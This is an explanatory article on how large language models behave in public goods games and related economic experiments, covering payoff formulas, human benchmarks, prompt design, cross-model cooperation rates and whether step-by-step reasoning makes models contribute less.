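# Language-model agents in public goods games and voluntary contribution experiments

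## The public goods game and how a language model is made to play it

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which several players each receive tokens or money and privately choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits the result equally among all players, regardless of what each contributed. Economists have run such games with human subjects since the 1970s to study how much people will voluntarily contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as clean air or public health. They call the standard version the voluntary contribution mechanism. More recently, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players.

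In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) describes a simple version of the game. Four students get $5 each, and each puts some amount between nothing and $5 in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. For each dollar a student contributes, that student gets back 50 cents and the other three get 50 cents each.

### The payoff formula

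Write $e$ for the endowment, $c_i$ for the contribution of player $i$, $N$ for the number of players and $\alpha$ for the multiplier, the factor by which the experimenter enlarges the pool. Player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j .$$

The bracketed term is what the player kept, and the rest is an equal share of the multiplied pool. The fraction $\alpha/N$ is what a player gets back from each token it contributes, which economists call the marginal per capita return. If this return is below 1, contributing a token always leaves the player with less than keeping it would, whatever the others do. If the multiplier $\alpha$ is above 1, each contributed token increases the group's total payoff. Self-interest and group interest conflict only when both conditions hold, that is, when $1 < \alpha < N$.

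Many experiments give four players 20 tokens each, multiply whatever they contribute by 1.6, and divide the result equally, so each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. A player who contributes one token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

| Choices | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
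| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |

The lone non-contributor in the last row keeps 20 tokens and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 more from the pool. This is free-riding, which means contributing nothing or very little while sharing in what others pay for. The free-rider earns 12 tokens more than under full cooperation, and the other three players each earn 8 fewer.

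Each player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so giving nothing is always its best response. All four giving nothing is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Total earnings are highest when everyone gives everything, which is called the social optimum.

The own return is the multiplier divided by the group size, so adding players without raising the multiplier reduces what each player gets back per token contributed. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the own return fell as the group grew. Raising the multiplier to keep the own return constant makes each contributed token worth more to the group. Other variants change the payoff formula by adding matching funds from outside or by paying out only if total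 contributions reach a threshold.

### What people do

Ledyard reports that total contributions by human players in games of this kind usually fall between 40% and 60% of the group optimum, so neither zero nor full contribution is a good forecast. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports a similar result for the four-player game above, with an average contribution of 9.53 tokens out of 20 in groups where nobody was allowed to use AI. Half is a rounded benchmark, though, and some subject pools start well below it.

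When the game repeats, contributions usually fall. Ledyard reproduces data from a 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas in which contributions averaged 51% of the endowment in the first of ten rounds and 37% in the last. The decline was much steeper with an own return of 0.3, where contributions fell from 43% to 17%, than with an own return of 0.75, where they fell from 60% to 57%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares LLMs with a human path that falls from 50% in round 1 to 15% in round 10. That path is a sensible yardstick at the own return of 0.4 used there, but would be a poor one at 0.75.

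Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups to see which design features affect contributions. A higher return on a player's own contribution, communication, keeping the same group together and positive framing all raised contributions. Unequal endowments, experienced players and asking players beforehand what they expected others to give all lowered them. LLM researchers set several of these features incidentally when they write a prompt.

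### The strategy method

A player who contributes little may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect little from the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, distinguished the two cases with the strategy method, in which a player states a contribution for each possible average contribution by the others.

Their 44 students in Zurich first had to answer ten control questions about the payoffs. Each then made an ordinary contribution and filled in a table with 21 rows, one for every average from 0 to 20 tokens. A four-sided die was rolled to pick one member of each group whose table would determine their contribution, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player's table had a 5 in the row for 6. The pool then held 23 tokens, and the fourth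 player, who had kept 15, earned 15 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. Since any row might affect how much real money they earned, subjects had a reason to fill in every row truthfully.

A purely selfish player writes 21 zeros, and 13 of the 44 students did. Half were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more, though most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. Another six gave more as others' contributions rose, but less once those contributions passed a certain level. Ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment.

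Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found 55% conditional cooperators and 23% free-riders. They also had the same people play ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and contributions fell in all six sessions. The decline follows from the tables. A person who gives a little less than he expects from others lowers the average, the others notice and expect less, and the next round starts from a lower point. This would happen even in a group with no outright free-riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications, and conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern.

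### Running the game with a language model

An LLM takes in and produces text, so a researcher has to put the whole experiment into text, starting with the instructions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, stayed close to a human experiment. Teo's prompt describes a "4-person decision task over 10 rounds" in which the model gets 20 tokens a round and each token in "a shared pot" returns 0.4 to every participant. The neutral version of the prompt avoids the words "public good" and "contribute".

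The prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) opens by calling the task a standard public-goods experiment, which makes it easy for a model to reproduce what textbooks report about such experiments. Omitting the name doesn't rule this out, because one model in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) identified the unnamed task as a classic "Public Goods Game" before choosing. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) adds to the rules that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. That is true, but the prompt leaves the model to work out from the payoff formula that each player does better by keeping its own tokens.

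The amount a player loses by contributing varies just as much. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten players and an own return of 0.3, so a player loses 70% of every token it contributes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses three players and multipliers up to 2.9, and at the highest multiplier a player loses only about 3%. Calling a model "cooperative" therefore means little unless this loss is also reported.

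Next the researcher fixes the form of the reply, because a program has to read it. Teo asks for a last line with the word "ANSWER" and a number. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) allows only a single integer, while Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ask for a decision and a verbal justification. A model that may print only an integer cannot work through the payoffs in writing first, unless it is a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a part of Teo's experiment where players could punish one another, the program recorded unreadable replies as zeros, and Teo warns that the punishment totals are too low as a result. If contributions were recorded the same way, an unreadable reply would count as free-riding.

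The program then sends the prompt to each player separately, collects the choices, works out the payoffs and starts the next round. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program pastes the record of earlier rounds into each new prompt. In one line of Teo's sample history, the player put in 12, the others put in 10, 14 and 8, and the player earned 25.6 tokens (8 kept, plus 0.4 × 44). Bin Tareaf's standard set-up gives players a memory of five rounds, so by round 10 they have no record of how the game opened. The three-player game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* gives players the full history.

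The most common setup is self-play, in which copies of the same model fill every seat in the group. In mixed groups, the other players are different models, scripted programs or people. Self-play removes most of the differences between players that human groups nearly always have. If 23% of people are free-riders, about 65% of randomly drawn groups of four contain at least one. With four copies of one model given the same instructions, either all of them free-ride or none do, apart from some randomness.

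That randomness comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time. Bin Tareaf uses 0.7, and Teo tried values from 0.2 to 1.3. In Teo's results, raising the temperature widened the scatter around one typical contribution but did not produce a population of free-riders and conditional cooperators. Pooling models of different sizes and settings came closer to the human spread of choices.

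The strategy method also needs care when adapted for a language model. Teo asked the model how much it would give at eleven levels of giving by the others, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, with twenty repetitions at each. No die roll decides which answer counts, and the prompt still describes ten rounds with a fixed group. Fischbacher and colleagues had their subjects play only once so that nobody would give more to build a reputation. If the model's answers to Teo's question rise with the others' giving, reputation-building might be the reason.

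### Counting games, and tokens that buy nothing

Researchers repeat each game many times, and the sample size is the number of games. From the second round on, players respond to what the others did before, so the contributions within one game are not independent. Bin Tareaf ran 30 games per model in the basic condition, each with four players and ten rounds. That makes 1,200 contributions per model but only 30 independent observations, and Bin Tareaf's tests rightly compare whole games. The 44 students in Zurich played a one-shot game and never reacted to one another, so each student counts as a separate observation.

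*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* reports 108 sessions, each with ten agents playing ten rounds, for a total of 10,800 decisions. The sessions are divided evenly among 36 conditions, so each condition has only three. If each session counts as one observation, an exact rank test comparing two conditions cannot return a two-sided p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap) below 0.1, so no two conditions could differ significantly on that test. Broader comparisons, such as all 54 anonymous sessions against all 54 public ones, are more reliable.

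Running more games does not always help. One of Bin Tareaf's models contributed half its endowment in the first round, with no measurable variation across 30 games. Another 30 games would have added no new information about that model or any other.

The 44 Zurich students took home about $21 on average, and each coin in the Bonn experiment of Atella-Suri and Kube was worth 10 cents. A model's tokens have no cash value, and its earnings are only text in the next prompt. The Nash equilibrium assumes that players want more tokens, but researchers may or may not give the model that aim. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, while Teo, in the competitive version of the prompt, instructed the model to maximise its own earnings. Without a stated goal, a model that contributes all 20 tokens has not made a mistake, and one that contributes none has not shown greed in the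 way a person keeping real money has.

### A stand-in for a person, or an agent

Researchers have LLMs play these games for two purposes. Bin Tareaf and Teo test whether a model can stand in for human subjects, which would make social experiments much cheaper. To succeed, the model must behave like people, including by free-riding and contributing less over time. Bin Tareaf counts a model's average contribution as human-like only if it lies demonstrably within 10 percentage points of the human benchmark. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues study models as agents that will act in the world, so they ask what the group achieves and who gains or loses.

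The same behaviour can pass as a simulation of people but fail to earn the group much, or the reverse. Four copies of a model that give all 20 tokens in every round are useless as simulated people, yet they earn 32 tokens each per round, the most the group can jointly get. Four copies whose contributions fall from half the endowment to 15% reproduce the human pattern almost perfectly, but earn only 21.8 tokens each in the last round.

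## How much language models contribute when left to their defaults

When a prompt states no goal, how much a model gives depends heavily on which model it is. Early experiments suggested that chatbots are more generous than people, but newer models vary so widely that this finding is now mainly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these early experiments, by Fontana and colleagues, in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated surprisingly often over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. That game resembles a public goods game with two players and an all-or-nothing contribution, because each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

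### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The prompts labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and stated the number of rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Affonso compares these rates with human averages of about 37% cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 37.7% of the endowment in the public goods experiments that Zelmer pooled.

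The models behaved much more alike in games that do not set self-interest against the group. Their scores on an index of competitiveness all fell between 0.28 and 0.38, and their success at coordinating with a partner fell between 0.62 and 0.85. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, a measure of how many steps of reasoning a model applies in games such as guessing a fraction of the average guess. For the 25 cooperation rates, the coefficient comes to about 0.5.

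The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a model took the cooperative option, averaged over ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and three are public goods games. The other three are a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go. In the public goods games, four players contribute between 0 and 10 tokens each, and a contributor gets back 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 of each token contributed, depending on the game. Affonso's tables don't give separate rates for the public goods games.

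For the strongest models, the average mostly reflects prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso had nine such "frontier" models play each scripted opponent once, with 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma and three for games in general. On that schedule, 52 of a model's 70 cooperation trials would be prisoner's dilemmas and only nine would be public goods games. Affonso lists a similar total, 72 trials, for Claude Opus 4.6.

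The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against one another and against copies of themselves, so the two groups faced different partners. Most models cooperate mainly after their partner has cooperated, so a model's partners affect how often it cooperates. When Claude Opus 4.6 made a choice, its partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to them as it did to its actual partners, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, compared with 68% for Opus. Different partners could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between the two models, although some of Opus's partners cooperated only because Opus had.

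*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, taken together, cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

In the first round no partner has acted yet, which makes it the cleanest view of what a model does by default.

| Model | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, first round |
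|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The differences between models remain in this check, and the range from lowest to highest is even wider. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time before it had any reason to distrust its partner.

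### Provider, size or generation

Affonso concludes that the company behind a model explains more of the variance in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning or generation. Affonso bases this on averages and ranges by company, because he judged that there were too few models per company for formal tests.

By a rough calculation from the published rates, grouping the 25 models by company accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates, but seven groups, three of them containing a single model, would account for about 25% by chance. Separating the nine frontier models from the other 16 accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% by chance. A model's tier therefore predicts cooperation about as well as its maker does, although the two tiers also faced different partners. Reasoning made little difference in the two cases where Affonso tested the same model with and without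 it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without.

For most models, the developer is also a poor predictor of how much they contribute. Contributions ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's six. Only Anthropic's four frontier models were close together, between 69.0% and 71.5%.

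Cooperation rates fell across successive versions of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). Neither trend held consistently across the company's other models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 (48.4% against 23.0%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). Anyone who tests a model before deploying it would therefore have to test it again after every upgrade. The experiments in this section do not cover GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, and results from earlier versions are a weak guide to how these models would behave.

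Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, also argues that cooperation varies by company. Four Chinese models wrote prisoner's dilemma strategies in prose, a fifth model turned them all into code, and the strategies then competed in simulated populations in which successful ones spread. Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the Chinese and Western averages were both 5%. However, the experiment used only one model per company, so it cannot separate a company's influence from a model's. Zúñiga Bolívar also asked each model for equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, so the results show how well a model's aggressive strategies fare, not how cooperative the model is by default.

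### Public goods contributions on their own

For contributions to an actual public good, Bin Tareaf's four-player game with an own return of 0.4 is more direct. Eight of the eleven models with complete results gave between 40% and 57% of their endowment in the first round. The exceptions all came from one company and one generation, Alibaba's Qwen3, which Bin Tareaf ran with its reasoning mode switched off:

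| Model | First-round contribution | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 95% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Contributions fell from everything to almost nothing as size increased, so for these models, knowing which company made a model does little to predict how much it contributes. Four models are too few to show that size caused the drop.

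The last column shows why the two games should not be treated as interchangeable. The smallest model never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but gave its whole endowment to the public good, and the largest did nearly the reverse. Bin Tareaf's models are all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so it is unknown whether frontier models are equally inconsistent. If they are, Affonso's pooled rates could be a very poor estimate of how much they would contribute.

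### What training might contribute

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions using example answers and ratings of its replies. Brookins and DeBacker attributed the cooperation they saw in GPT-4 to this second stage. Affonso similarly suggests that companies' models differ because each company has its own method for teaching a model how to behave. On this account, the companies all train on much the same mathematical and logical text, which would make their models' competitive play similar.

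The models' written explanations fit this account. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times, while GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus. Affonso suggests the difference may come from Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles, but acknowledges that observing finished models cannot establish this. A model's explanation may also accompany its choice without having produced it.

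Instruction training does not always raise models' contributions. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that contributions in repeated public goods games, averaged over seven model lines, were lower after instruction training than before it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, trace some cooperation to the first stage of training, before instruction training. They examined Llama-3-8B as it played the prisoner's dilemma, using the logit lens, a technique that converts the model's state after each layer of processing into the answer it would give if it stopped there. Through roughly the first three-quarters of the layers, the model leaned towards defecting. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95%, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. The jump also appeared in the version without instruction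 training, so instruction training may have adjusted it but did not create it.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" caused the jump. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos relabelled the options "Circle" and "Square" and kept the payoffs the same, cooperation by three larger models fell from 89–100% to 36–52%. Such wording cannot explain why Claude models always cooperated in Affonso's first rounds, because the options there were single letters.

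Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also argue that the size of the last-layer correction predicts how a model plays when it reasons step by step, but their own figures for Llama-3-70B contradict this. The model still leaned 82% towards cooperating after its last layer, yet it defected almost every time when told to reason.

### Even splits as focal points

Many of Bin Tareaf's models opened with contributions near 50%, perhaps because half is an obvious focal point, an option that players pick because it stands out. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B, gave half almost every time.

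When two people divide a fixed sum, half is the fair answer because it leaves them with equal amounts. In a public goods game, four players who all give the same amount end up equally well off whatever that amount is, so half is no fairer than any other equal contribution. A model that gives half may be carrying over the answer from sharing problems. It may equally be repeating the textbook result that people start by giving about half. Its opening contribution alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

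It also cannot show whether a model has a default contribution, an amount it keeps giving even when the stakes or returns change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found evidence of this in a game where players pay towards a target to avert a possible loss. Four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk of loss as at any other level. When there was a risk, the models usually gave close to an equal share of the target. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost the same amount whether that risk was low or high.

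### Features that shift giving

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* provides the most detailed evidence on what happens inside a model. It examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 with an anonymous recipient who has no say. Under a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. Adding the word "generous" to the prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while adding "selfish" cut it to 22.1%.

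The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts and differed consistently across eight rewordings.

To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the "selfish" run. Replacing the values of 328 features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to 327 features associated with quicker judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and to a random set of similar size by 0.6. The reverse swap raised giving under the "selfish" prompt.

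The researchers then combined the differences into a single adjustment to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved giving towards zero.

The meaning of the features is less certain. The researchers classed a feature as fairness-related if it made words such as "half", "equal" or "50" more likely, and as self-interested if it favoured words such as "zero" or "keep". In a task where the answer is a number, a feature that favours "50" may help produce the answer without being a reason for it. As a check, the researchers applied the same adjustment to three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. The correct answers were 1, 5 and 7, so the check does little to rule out a specific pull towards 0 or 50.

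A dictator game has no free-riding problem, because each dollar the giver loses goes to the recipient, the total stays at $100, and nobody else can give in the giver's place. Generosity in it is therefore only indirect evidence about behavior in public goods games. The researchers also applied the same adjustment in a one-shot public goods game with four players, $20 each and an own return of 0.5. Adding the adjustment increased contributions and subtracting it reduced them, so at least some of what drives giving in this model is common to both games.

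## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes models free-ride

In 2025, two teams reported that language models contribute less to a public good when they reason step by step before choosing. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, added reasoning instructions to an ordinary model, then compared ordinary models with reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had both kinds of model play a longer game with rewards and punishments. The reasoning models contributed less in both experiments, but whether reasoning was the cause is harder to establish, and newer models give mixed results.

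### Asking GPT-4o to reason first

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more than those who took longer. Later experiments with people had mixed results. Li and Shirado wanted to know whether language models follow the same pattern.

The game has four players with 100 points each. A player either contributes all 100 points or keeps them. The pool doubles before everyone gets an equal share, so each contributed point returns 0.5 points to the contributor. The prompt states no goal. It also describes "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" as uncertain, so the model can't tell whether it will meet the same players again.

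Without further instructions, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and varied the number of steps. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps, it was 33%. In a separate test of reflection, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again. That cut the contribution rate by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

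Each method has a weakness. Asking a model to reconsider may by itself lead it to switch answers, and a model that starts at 96% has almost no room to rise. The chain-of-thought prompt avoids this by asking for only one decision, but Li and Shirado required those replies to follow a fixed template, while the other replies were free text. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and produced similar drops, reasoning is the most likely explanation for both.

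One of the five-step replies may show how the drop happens. GPT-4o clarified the objective, considered contributing, considered keeping the points, and compared the outcomes. Its last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary and reasoning models from five companies, running 100 trials per model in each game. The table shows the share of trials in which each model cooperated and, for the dictator game, the share of its points it gave away.

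| Ordinary → reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

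The reasoning version was less generous in all 15 comparisons. However, GPT-4o and o1 are separate models. Li and Shirado assume that the two models share much of their training because OpenAI released them only seven months apart, but the training that taught o1 to reason may also have changed its choices in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 free-rode most of the time even without a reasoning mode.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B provide a better test because the same model can be run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on lowered Claude's contribution rate by only 6 percentage points, but it lowered Qwen's by 64, changing Qwen from a frequent contributor into a complete free-rider.

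The other three games measure willingness to punish. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and if the model refuses, both get nothing. The model states the lowest offer it would accept, so a higher number means it is more willing to punish a low offer. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 away from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model can do the same to a stranger who has taken points from someone else.

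All five reasoning models punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts when they were the victims. Results in the other two games varied by company. o1 punished the stranger in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on punished the stranger every time, slightly more often than their non-reasoning versions. R1 also demanded at least 22 points in the ultimatum game, compared with 10 for V3. The paper's abstract describes a consistent reduction in norm enforcement, but the reasoning model was more punitive in four of the 15 comparisons.

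### Mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1

Li and Shirado tested whether o1 would earn more by free-riding. They formed groups of four with every mix of GPT-4o and o1, and ran each mix 100 times. Each run lasted ten rounds, a number the models did not know.

Over the ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals only make sense as the points a group gained beyond what it would have had if its players had kept everything. The largest possible gain is 4,000. Groups earned less the more o1 players they had.

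In a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. When two of each played together, GPT-4o began by contributing about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. At those rates, an o1 player earns 195 points on average in the first round and a GPT-4o player earns 120. Each player in a group of four GPT-4o players would also earn 195 points, so o1 earned more than its partners but no more than it could have earned by cooperating in a fully cooperative group.

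Even that advantage shrank. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and its contributions fell fastest in the groups with the most o1 players. o1's contributions rose somewhat, but not enough to compensate. In the evenly mixed groups, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

### Rewards, punishments and a choice of group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that does not. Each player then gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides among that group's members. If all seven are in the same group, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

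Players also get a second set of 20 tokens each round, which members of the sanctioning group can spend to reward or punish one another. A reward costs the giver one token and adds one to the recipient's earnings, while a punishment costs one token and takes away three. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each player earns 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributes or punishes, each earns 40. The program shuffles the players' numbers every round, so no player can build a reputation.

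The table counts a player as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
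| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. The paper's subtitle calls reasoning models free-riders, which fits o1-mini well, since its contributions declined to zero. The label fits o3-mini badly at the low and medium settings, where it gave about half its tokens each round and hardly ever free-rode.

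Because of the cost, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting had only one run each, so each of their averages comes from a single independent observation. The other models had five runs each, which is still few.

The o3-mini results also run against the headline claim that more reasoning makes models more selfish. Contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, these results are weak evidence about the effect of extra reasoning in either direction, because the high setting was run only once and the settings may not differ much in how much reasoning they produce. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that such settings changed the length of a model's reasoning only modestly and worked more like an upper limit.

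Higher contributions did not raise o3-mini's earnings. At the high setting it earned 37.0 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished, because each punishment destroys four tokens. Rewards only move a token from one player to another. From its contributions alone, o3-mini would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round, so punishment cost each player more than ten. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most of any model, although Llama-3.3-70B contributed five tokens more per round.

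People in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. A simpler explanation for the ordinary models is that their groups had no free-riders, so they had little reason to punish anyone. The results for o1-preview are stronger evidence for their doubt, because it almost never punished even though half of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

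Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, using different multipliers, endowments and punishment costs. They ran each variation once, and Llama still contributed far more than o1-mini. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%.

The reply format in this experiment required every model to give its reasoning before its decision. GPT-4o therefore reasoned briefly in writing before it contributed, and it never free-rode. In Li and Shirado's game, a few written steps were enough to make the same model keep its points most of the time. The games differ in several ways that could explain the different results, including the chance to earn rewards, the many repeated rounds and the option of giving part of the endowment. Still, written reasoning alone does not reliably turn GPT-4o into a free-rider.

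### Selfish aims or better arithmetic

Neither team told the models what to aim for, though the prompts of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lean towards individual gain. They show each player its running total and past rank, and include an instruction to reason deeply about "the best strategy" when choosing a group. In a one-round game, a model that calculates correctly should contribute nothing if it takes this to mean earning the most tokens for itself, and everything if it aims to maximize the group's earnings.

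Reasoning could therefore lower contributions in two ways. It might lead a model to adopt a selfish aim, or the model might assume a selfish aim from the start and need reasoning to work out what follows from it.

The dictator game helps to separate these explanations because keeping the points obviously leaves a player with more. Reasoning cut Qwen3-30B's giving in that game from 50% to 10%, which suggests that it changed the model's goal. GPT-4o gave 50% and o1 gave 42%, a much smaller gap, although their contribution rates in the public goods game were 96% and 20%. Most of their difference in the public goods game probably comes from working out the payoffs, or from expecting the other players to keep their points.

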